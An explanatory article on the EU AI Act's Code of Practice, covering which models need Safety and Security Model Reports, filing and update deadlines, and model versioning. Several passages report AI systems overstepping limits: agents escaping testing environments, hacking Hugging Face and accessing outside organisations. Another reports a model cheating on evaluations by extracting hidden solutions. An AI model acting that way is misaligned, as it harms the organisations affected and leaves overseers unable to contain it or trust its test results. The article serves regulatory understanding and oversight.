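# Deadlines, updates and reduced duties for "similarly safe" models under the EU AI Code of Practice

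## Which models need a Safety and Security Model Report

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots and coding agents. Developers of the most capable of these models have extra duties concerning large-scale harm, and a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting them. The central document in that procedure is the Safety and Security Model Report ("Model Report"), in which a developer describes what harm a model could do, how it tested for that harm, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

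When a developer must tell the regulator about a model's dangers, and when it may say less, depends largely on dates, on changes to the model after release, and on how the model compares with one already shown to be safe. That comparison can relieve the developer of some duties. These duties apply only if the model falls under the rules and the developer has chosen to follow the Code.

### The Act, the Code and the AI Office

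Article 55 of the Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (hereafter "systemic-risk models") to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The article does not specify how much testing is enough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" on how developers should carry out such duties.

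The Code is meant to fill that gap. The Commission appointed nine independent experts to lead the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, break Article 55 down into ten commitments with detailed measures under each. Commitment 7 is the Model Report. (The Code's two other chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all general-purpose models.)

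A developer that signs the Code (a signatory) can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the AI Office will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and the Commission may count their adherence in their favour when it sets a fine.

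Signing does not prove compliance, though, and the Code's statement of objectives says that even adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it. The Code does not give developers who follow it the legal presumption of conformity that harmonised European standards will give once they exist. So the Commission could in principle accept that a signatory had carried out every measure and still find a breach of Article 55. The Commission's guidelines are also only its own reading of the law, since the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret it.

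A developer that refuses to sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 and must show by other means that it meets them. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the developer's measures with the Code's, and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Model Report is therefore required only of signatories with systemic-risk models. Other developers of such models must still explain to the AI Office how they comply, but not necessarily in this document or on this timetable.

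### What counts as a systemic-risk model

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread through the products that others build on the model. A model with high-impact capabilities is automatically classified as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent.

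"Most advanced" is hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), that is, single steps of arithmetic. The Commission's rough line for calling something a general-purpose model at all is 10²³, a hundred times lower. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would therefore need

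6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which puts it just over the line.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate their training compute before the main training run starts. A developer that chose the plan above on 2 March would have to notify the Commission by 16 March, well before there was a model to test.

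The developer may submit an argument that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that safeguards make the model harmless. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good filters is still a systemic-risk model, and the filters belong in the risk assessment that follows. Releasing the model openly does not remove the duties either, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover systemic-risk models.

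The Commission treats everything a developer does after pre-training, the large initial training run that gives a model its general abilities, as part of the life of one model. A chat version, a coding version and a compressed version of the same base therefore count as one model, and the Model Report has to cover the versions on the market. Much of what companies announce as a new release may legally be a change to an old model, so the rules on updates matter as much as the rules on first reports.

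The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models in scope. They also warned that the threshold was becoming outdated, since on some estimates hundreds of models would pass it within a few years, most of them presumably far from the frontier. The Commission accepts that what counts as "high-impact" changes over time. But the threshold in the Act applies until someone changes it, and until then a developer whose model has fallen behind the frontier must argue that the rules should not apply to that model.

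The Commission can change the threshold on its own, by a delegated act, and has been under pressure to do so. The MLex reporter Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the threshold was still the same on 9 April 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission's announcement of the start of enforcement that August did not mention a new threshold.

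### Who has signed

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code. The European Commission's official page for it, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must provide Model Reports like the others but must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright some other way.

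An earlier version of the European Commission's list of signatories had 28 names. Eight have since come off the list and one has been added. The eight were small firms such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and none was a leading developer. Many of the remaining signatories probably have no systemic-risk model either, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many Model Reports the AI Office receives.

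Meta is the main company refusing to sign the Code. It declined at the outset, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and was still not listed as a signatory in September 2026. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Their absence leaves a significant gap in the Code's coverage because Chinese open-weight models are strong, although Article 55 also binds these companies if they offer a systemic-risk model in the EU.

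### What goes into the report

Five measures of the Code fix the contents of a Model Report.

| Measure | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | A description of the model: how it works, how the developer trained it, what it can do and tends to do, its expected uses, the versions on the market, and the principles and system prompt meant to govern its behaviour |
| 7.2 | The reasons for going ahead: why the risks are acceptable and with what safety margin, what would overturn that judgement, and how the company reached its decision |
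| 7.3 | The evidence: risk analysis, all relevant test results with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, the safeguards, and development plans for the next six months |
| 7.4 | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for using no outside evaluators |
| 7.5 | Anything about the model that changes the wider risk picture, such as a much more efficient architecture or reasoning that humans find harder to read |

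The duty to update the report depends on whether its justification under Measure 7.2 still holds. Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may give less detail where their size requires it.

The report is based on what the Code calls a full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process ("full assessment"), which has four steps. A signatory must complete one before placing a model on the market, meaning its first release in the EU, and again when certain later events occur. It does not have to repeat earlier work that is still sound.

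1. **Identify the risks.** The developer always has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It then looks for others particular to the model, and writes scenarios of how each risk could play out.
2. **Analyse each risk.** This combines outside information, such as incident records and the literature, with state-of-the-art tests of the model itself. The developer uses both to estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number, a range or a word like "moderate".
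3. **Judge whether the risks are acceptable.** The developer compares the results with criteria set out in its Framework, the company-wide document on how it handles systemic risk. For the four fixed risks these criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. A safety margin has to allow for error, including tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do.
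4. **Reduce the risks if they are not acceptable.** The developer adds safeguards and then starts again at identification. It may not go ahead until the answer comes out as acceptable.

Suppose a developer's Framework places a model in a cyber tier once it succeeds in half of a set of simulated break-ins, and the company will release models in that tier only with strong filters and vetted access. A new model succeeds in 42% of the break-ins, but the company's earlier models gained about ten percentage points after release as users found better prompts and tools. Adding that margin brings the figure to 52%, so the model counts as having reached the tier, and the developer has to put the filters in place and assess the model again.

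The scheme's weak spot is that the Code gives no figure for acceptable risk, so the company in the example chose the 50% line itself. It must justify that line and disclose it to the AI Office, which can challenge it. But the company still decides whether to release the model, and the Code does not make it wait for approval.

### When the rules bite

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This group includes the models that the Code's chairs named as examples in July 2025. The Commission applies the later date to such a model throughout its life, so a version built in 2026 on a base first released in early 2025 also seems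 to qualify.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, did not change the date when enforcement starts. Its opening recitals attribute the amendments mainly to delays in preparing standards and national authorities for "high-risk AI systems", a separate category in the Act that covers particular uses of AI. During negotiations, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had already judged that postponing the high-risk duties would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on 2 August as planned. The Omnibus may still affect some Model Reports, because it adds definitions of small and mid-cap companies to the Act. The Code relies on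 the Act's definitions, so these could determine which companies may file a less detailed report.

The Commission can now demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and that refusing a request for information is itself punishable. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which began during the first year, as the AI Office's preferred tool, with the formal powers held in reserve.

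The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI developers in the EU. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients. Mätzler adds that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

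## When the first report is due

A signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the day it places the model on the market. Several other deadlines come first, and the earliest can fall before training starts.

### The steps before release

The developer must first notify the European Commission under Article 52 of the Act, within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The notification can be short, but it must give the estimated training compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer reached it. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. A developer that plans to stay below the threshold must still keep counting during training, because the total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data, even data the developer discards. A model planned at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP can therefore cross the threshold late, during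 a long round of post-training.

The Code of Practice requires a signatory to confirm its Framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. A Framework is confirmed when everyone who must approve it under the company's own rules has done so. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. A company that already has a Framework from earlier models has presumably met the confirmation deadline, though it must keep the document up to date.

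The timing matters because the Framework contains the risk tiers by which the company will judge its model. A company that waits until two weeks before release to confirm it may have already seen half the test results, instead of committing to the tiers before training, when it has none. The four-week rule mostly prevents such a delay, since most developers have to notify before training starts. A company can still revise its tiers later, but it must record the change and the reasons in a changelog that goes to the AI Office.

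During development, the company runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, for example each time training compute grows by a certain amount. Before release, it must complete the full assessment and find the risks acceptable. It writes up the results in the Model Report and gives the AI Office access to it by the time of release, through a public link or a secure channel. It may black out only what a national security law requires, which for an American company could be an American law.

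### The 15-day delay

A signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim Model Report without delay and the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith.

The interim report covers only the company's case that the risks are acceptable (Measure 7.2) and anything about the model that changes the wider risk picture (Measure 7.5). It can leave out the model description, test results and samples, safeguard details and outside evaluators' reports. So for up to three weeks, the AI Office may have the company's conclusion and reasoning but not most of the evidence.

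The Code does not define good faith, require a formal application, or specify how a company finds out what the AI Office thinks. A company that takes the extra time without asking risks learning after release that the AI Office disagrees, which would make its report late. It would be safer to raise the matter beforehand.

A company can delay delivering the report, but it must still complete the full assessment by release, so it cannot use the three weeks to finish testing the model for bioweapons risks. Commitment 7 also requires signatories to create the report before release. On a literal reading, the delay gives them time for approvals, corrections and legal review of an existing report. Companies will probably use it to finish writing as well. If the AI Office suspects that a company is still testing, it can ask for the assessment records, which signatories have to keep.

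### A calendar for 1 March 2027

Suppose a signatory wants to release a new model in the EU on Monday 1 March 2027. Ignoring public holidays, these are the latest possible dates:

| Date | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 February | The company has begun its evaluations, if they take 20 business days |
| Monday 15 February | The company has confirmed its Framework |
| Monday 22 February | The AI Office has the Framework, if the company confirmed it on the last possible day |
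| Friday 26 February | The company has finished its evaluations |
| Monday 1 March | The full assessment is complete and the risks are acceptable. The AI Office has the Model Report, or an interim report if the company is using the delay |
| Monday 22 March | The AI Office has the full report after the longest permitted delay |

The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time to design, debug and run the evaluations and analyse the results for most risks and test methods. In this calendar the work ends on a Friday and the model comes out on the Monday, so the company has only a weekend to estimate the risks, decide whether they are acceptable and write the report. A realistic plan would allow more time. If the tests showed that the model needed stronger filters, a week to build them and two weeks to retest the model would push the release to 22 March and the deadline for a delayed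 report to 12 April.

The company may have to start even earlier to find outside evaluators. The Code excuses a signatory from using them if it looked early and found none who were qualified, and it suggests looking through, for example, a public call open for 20 business days. The company would have to open such a call by 4 January to finish it before testing starts on 1 February.

The 15 February date for the Framework is also generous, because it applies only if the company notified the Commission on or after 18 January. With an earlier notification, the four-week limit runs out first. A developer that settled its training plan on 1 June 2026 would have had to notify the Commission by 15 June. If it notified that day, its Framework would have been due by 13 July, more than seven months before release.

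### What the AI Office can do on release day

A report that reaches the AI Office an hour before release meets the deadline, and the Office does not have to approve it. Reading it properly would take days at least, so the public will have the model before the Office has formed a view.

The AI Office should know something about the model by then. It has the notification, usually from months before, and the Framework, which includes the company's forecast of when its models will reach the next risk tier. If the company has filed a report on an earlier model, that report describes its development plans for the following six months. The Commission also encourages informal contact during training, partly to help companies release on time, and through it a company can hear objections while it still has time to act on them.

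After release, the AI Office can ask for more samples from the evaluations and fuller documentation of the tests and safeguards. If the answers do not satisfy it, it can use the formal powers the Commission gained in August 2026, which go as far as a recall. But the Commission has promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach", so a recall in the first week is unlikely unless something has gone badly wrong. The unit that evaluates models is also small, with 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, says the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

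The lack of prior approval matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download. If the AI Office objects to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can add a filter or switch the model off. The developer cannot do either to copies that people downloaded on 1 March, even if the AI Office objects after receiving a full report on 22 March. The Code allows the delay for both kinds of release, but the AI Office would have good reason to be stricter about it for downloadable models.

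A report has some value even if nobody reads it, because the company has committed itself in writing, before any accident, to specific reasons for thinking the model is safe and to the conditions under which those reasons would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the company cannot claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

### What counts as placing on the market

All the release dates above depend on when the developer places the model on the market. The Act defines this as the model's "first making available" on the Union market. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

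The European Commission lists several examples: access through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model), a cloud service, a download from a public repository, a copy on a customer's own machines, a chatbot on the web, and a phone app. For each model, only the first of these events counts. If a developer opens its API to European customers on a Monday and launches a chatbot that Friday, the report is due on the Monday. The same rule applies to developers based outside the EU.

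A customer's EU launch can also trigger the developer's deadline. Suppose an American developer licenses its model to an American software firm, which builds it into an app and launches it in France. In the Commission's view, the model reaches the EU market on the day of the French launch, and the developer is responsible for it. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding use in the EU. If the software firm launches in France anyway, the firm then counts as the model's provider and takes on the duties.

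### Internal use

Developers often use a model themselves well before they sell it. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, and that Anthropic's staff increasingly used Claude Opus 4.6 late in its training. If internal use counted as placing on the market, the Model Report would be due when that use began. For a model used internally for six months before a release on 1 March 2027, the report would be due about 1 September 2026.

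The Commission thinks some internal use counts. Its guidelines include cases where a developer uses a model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens customers' messages for a chatbot sold in Europe would seem to qualify, as would one that sorts job applications from Europeans. A model that only helps researchers plan experiments probably would not.

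The Act gives this reading some support. One of its recitals treats a model as placed on the market when the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use in the EU. Pistillo also considers an argument from Article 2(1)(c), which covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU even when the company is elsewhere.

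The first argument against is that a company using its own model has not "supplied" it to anyone in the ordinary sense of the word. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around market release, and that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

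These exclusions do not cover everything a developer does internally. It is hard to argue that a model has a purely scientific purpose if the company plans to sell it, and screening customers' messages is not development work. The Commission therefore has the stronger argument when a model already helps to deliver a product, but its argument is weaker when the model only helps to build the next one. That weakness matters because using AI to automate AI research is one of the internal uses that cause most concern, and the Code lists the capability for it as a source of systemic risk. Pistillo regards the whole question as open.

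The dispute became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information after it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers dispute that it does.

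The Commission told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Even if that is right, the Model Report is due only when the model reaches the market. A developer can have duties to assess risks, protect the model and report serious incidents throughout development, so it may owe the AI Office an incident report months before it owes a Model Report. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report after its models escaped from testing in May and interacted with RubyGems.

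### Releases to selected users

Developers sometimes give a few chosen users access to a powerful model before or instead of a public release. The Act has no exception for this and sets no minimum number of customers. If ten companies in the EU get access by invitation, the developer has already supplied the model on the EU market, so any later public launch is not the first supply.

The Code's list of safety measures supports the same conclusion. It suggests that developers limit access to vetted users and then widen it based on "post-market monitoring", which the Code defines as beginning only once a model is on the market. The drafters evidently expected a limited release to come after the model is placed on the market.

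Suppose the company in the calendar above gives three customers in Paris a preview on 1 February, before the public launch on 1 March. It would have to start evaluations by 4 January, confirm the Framework by 18 January and deliver the report by 1 February, or by 22 February with the delay. The public launch might still require an update, because far more people would be using the model.

Claude Mythos Preview was a harder case because Anthropic largely kept it out of the EU. Anthropic announced the model's hacking abilities in April 2026 and gave it to a small group of mainly American companies so they could fix security holes in their software. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the Commission tried for weeks to get access and failed. Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says*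 (2026) reported that by early May, Anthropic had briefed Commission officials, who were still assessing what the model meant under EU law.

If no user in the EU had access, the plain definition was not met and no Model Report was due. The law firm CMS considers another way the Act might apply in its commentary *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. The Act also applies where people in the EU use the output of an AI system, but CMS found it unclear whether this would cover a model that is blocked in the EU and then used to hack software there. CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for research and testing if it had to. That seems doubtful for the preview as a whole, because the companies were using Mythos to secure their own products, which looks more like ordinary use than a test of the model.

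The Decoder pointed to the Commission's guideline on internal processes as another way the rules might apply. That guideline would cover Anthropic if its own use of Mythos was essential to a service it sold in Europe. The case for coverage is weaker when the model helps fix a product. If Mythos finds bugs in a company's router software and the company then sells the repaired routers in Germany, the routers do not contain the model.

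EU authorities may themselves be among the selected users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that a US export order in June cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, while some early testers such as Cisco kept their preview access. By September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, which was still limited to approved users, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Giving an agency access only to test a model probably does not place it on the market, because the developer is hardly supplying it for use in a commercial activity. The opposite reading would also be perverse, since a developer would have to file its report before letting a public body look at the model.

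Only selected users could access Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026. Here too, the limited release counted if one of those users was a business in the EU. Even then, Google may not have owed a new Model Report, because it had already released another Gemini 4 model, Argon, and Carbon could legally be a version of the same model.

### New model or new version

Whether a model is new depends on its large pre-training run, not its product name, because the European Commission treats everything the developer does after that run as work on the same model. Small experimental runs beforehand do not count. Carbon and Argon are therefore versions of one model if Google built them from the same pre-training run, however different their scores, but Carbon is a new model if it had its own run.

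Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) also treats the pre-training run as central to whether a model changed by its original developer is still the same model. The guidelines set no limit on how much further training that developer can do, so it could double the training compute through reinforcement learning (training by reward) without creating a new model.

The Commission uses a different test when another company makes the change. That company becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, this happens when the change uses more than a third of the compute used for the original model. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect the risk, so the company making them should be responsible for them. This implies that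 the original developer should be able to foresee the effects of smaller changes and cover them in its own assessment.

Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Another company would pass the one-third mark if it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the model. If that company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore passes the mark only if it does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. Developers that keep their training compute secret can lower the mark for companies that modify their models.

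If a company modifies a systemic-risk model with enough compute to pass the threshold, the result counts as its own systemic-risk model. The company must notify the Commission and, if it has signed the Code, produce its own Model Report. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently use this much compute. But compute is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge describes institutions whose fine-tuning of open models quickly had a material effect on the models' capabilities, even with fairly small data sets. Because compute is only a guide, such a change could still count as significant below the threshold, but a company that checks only its compute would probably miss it.

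Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, is harder to classify. Suppose the larger model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer trains the smaller one from scratch with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the compute used to generate the outputs. If that training counts as a large pre-training run, the smaller model is new, and it falls below the threshold because the developer need not count the compute that went into the larger model. It would then probably need no Model Report unless its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models or the Commission designated it. If it is instead a version of the larger model, the existing report has to cover it. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that blur this boundary, and therefore interpret "model" broadly. That favours treating the smaller model as a version, but training from scratch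 looks like a new pre-training run, which favours treating it as a new model. A developer with a very capable distilled model would do well to ask the AI Office.

The classification determines what a signatory has to file, as these examples show:

| What happens | Legal position | What the signatory files |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a model from a new large pre-training run | New model | A notification if the model will pass the threshold, then a new Model Report by release |
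| A developer gives an existing model much more reinforcement learning and lets it operate a computer | Same model | Probably an updated report, with a full assessment before release |
| A developer releases a compressed copy with no new abilities or uses | Same model | Probably nothing new for this change alone |
| Another company changes the model with more than a third of its original compute | Probably a new model with a new provider | The other company's own notification and report, if it is a signatory |
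| Another company does light fine-tuning | Usually the same model | Nothing from that company; an update from the original developer if the change undermines its case for safety |

A new systemic-risk model always needs a report, even if it is weaker than the developer's last one. The developer may combine the reports on several models if its work on one makes no sense without the others. New versions of a model leave more to the developer's judgement, because they require an update to the report only if the developer has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, or if a regular update is due.

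A developer must notify the Commission of every new model that passes the compute threshold. If a major release appears without a notification, the developer is presumably treating it as a version of an older model, and the AI Office can ask which pre-training run the release came from.

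## When a report must be updated

A Model Report describes a model at one moment, but the model and its surroundings keep changing after release. Measure 7.6 of the Code therefore requires signatories to update the report when something seriously weakens their case that the risks are acceptable. They must also send an update on their most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has weakened that case. Both kinds of update involve another full assessment.

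### What weakens the case for safety

A company must update its report once it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its case, even without proof that the model has become dangerous.

The company in the earlier example requires strong filters once a model's success rate in simulated break-ins, plus a ten-point safety margin, reaches 50%. Suppose its next model succeeds in 35% of them. The total is 45%, so the company releases the model without the filters. If further training raises the measured rate to 38%, the total is 48% and the case for going without filters still holds. If the rate rises to 43%, the total is 53%, and the company has to reassess the model and update its report. The company still needs the full margin, because the new test can underestimate the model's abilities by as much as the old one. A measured rate below 50% is therefore a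 weak reason not to update.

Most cases are less tidy, and the Code gives five examples of grounds for an update.

The company itself sets some of the triggers. It must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case would fail in the report (Measure 7.2, point 2), and it has grounds for an update when one of them is met. A company might write that its case on bioweapons fails if any known jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) defeats its filter in more than 1% of attempts. If a researcher then publishes a jailbreak that works in 30% of attempts, the condition has clearly been met. If the company had written only that its case depends on effective safeguards, it could dispute for weeks whether one jailbreak was enough to make the case fail. Vague conditions favour the company, so the AI Office should object to them when it receives the first report.

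A company must also update its report when the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially. The Code mentions further post-training, new tools and more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. Extra inference compute can change how a model behaves even when its parameters stay the same. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents using a very large amount of reasoning effort drove most of the incident, and that some agents tried riskier strategies as their effort rose. If a company tests a model at medium effort and later sells a maximum-effort setting, the model it sells may therefore behave differently from the one in its report.

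Sometimes only a model's use changes. Suppose a company assessed the risk of mass manipulation when its model had two million European users, mostly programmers. If a messaging service then builds the model into an app with 100 million users, the company has to look at its case again, even though another firm made that decision.

Serious incidents and near misses can also require an update to the Model Report, even when they involve another company's model. The Code refers to any "similar model", which Samwald and colleagues define as one that the signatory assumes, from the information it has, to be materially similar in capabilities, propensities and affordances. If a rival's coding agent deletes a hospital's patient records, a company selling a comparable agent should ask whether its own could do the same. A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did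 not, such as when an agent obtains a water utility's control passwords but never uses them. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses. Under the Code, a near miss does not by itself require an incident report.

Finally, the tests behind the report may turn out to be poor evidence, or researchers may develop much better ones. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found more attempted cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack*. METR considered the model's scores basically worthless because it had extracted hidden solutions during software tasks. A company that found the same problem in its own safety tests could no longer rely on the results in its report. The scores would no longer measure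 the ability in question, even though cheating usually raises them and the error might therefore seem to be on the safe side. The report should also cover the model's tendency to cheat.

It is unclear whether each of these examples is enough on its own to require an update. The example on incidents requires only that an incident or near miss has occurred, so on a literal reading every near miss at every comparable developer would force an update. The Code's parallel rule on Frameworks covers only incidents likely to show that a risk is unacceptable. It makes sense to read the same limit into the rule on Model Reports, since no company could repeat its assessment after every near miss in the industry. But then the company decides which incidents matter, and the AI Office may not hear about the others until the next regular update.

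### How companies learn of a problem

The time a company has to complete an update starts when it becomes aware of the grounds for one, so a company that never looked for problems would seldom have to update its report. The Code reduces this risk by requiring post-market monitoring (Measure 3.5) from the model's release until its retirement, partly to establish whether the report needs an update. A company that builds its own products on the model must also monitor the model in those products.

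The company can choose among methods such as user feedback, bug bounties, analysis of usage logs, and searches of public forums and known malware. Its choice depends partly on how it released the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can look for suspicious patterns in its logs. If the model is open, the company cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, so it has to rely much more on what others report.

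Outside testers are probably the best source of bad news about a model, because they have no product to sell. A signatory normally has to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also show them the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, where available. It may not train on their test runs without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it normally cannot hold back their findings for more than 30 business days.

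These findings can trigger an update even if no harm has occurred. For example, if an evaluator shows that the model can plan a cyberattack that the company's own testers thought was beyond it, the company has grounds to reassess the model.

### Deadlines for an update

For most events, the company should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for updating. The Code sets no number of days for this, but it describes 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. An ordinary update that takes six weeks would therefore be easy to defend, but one that takes four months would not.

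In the meantime, the company must keep assessing and reducing risks, as it must throughout the model's life. If it concludes that a risk is unacceptable, it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. The Code does not specifically address whether the model may stay on sale while the company is deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A cautious company would restrict the affected feature until it had decided.

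The deadline is stricter when the company causes the problem by deliberately changing the model. The company must then finish the full assessment and the update before it offers the change on the EU market. For example, a company that wants to give its model a web browser must first test the model with the browser.

A company should be able to release an emergency fix before it completes the assessment. When it blocks a newly discovered jailbreak, for example, the jailbreak is what triggers the report update. If the fix triggered it, the company would have to leave the jailbreak working for weeks during the assessment. A fix that also made the model much more capable would still need testing before release.

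The company must deliver an updated report to the AI Office within five business days of confirming the update, as it must with a Framework. A first report is due by release day. So if an upgrade counts as a new version of an old model, the public may have the upgrade several days before the AI Office receives the updated report.

The 15-business-day delay also applies to updates, on the same conditions as for a first report. The extra time seems to start when the normal five business days end, for a total of 20. Suppose a company confirms an update on Friday 7 May 2027 and switches on the new tools on Monday 10 May. The AI Office should have the update by Friday 14 May, or by Friday 4 June if the company uses the delay. The tools could then be live for 25 days before the AI Office sees the test results.

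A slow approval procedure could add to the delay. A company might call its update complete on release day but have its board approve it a month later, so that the five days start only at approval. The AI Office could reasonably object that a report isn't complete until it has its required approvals.

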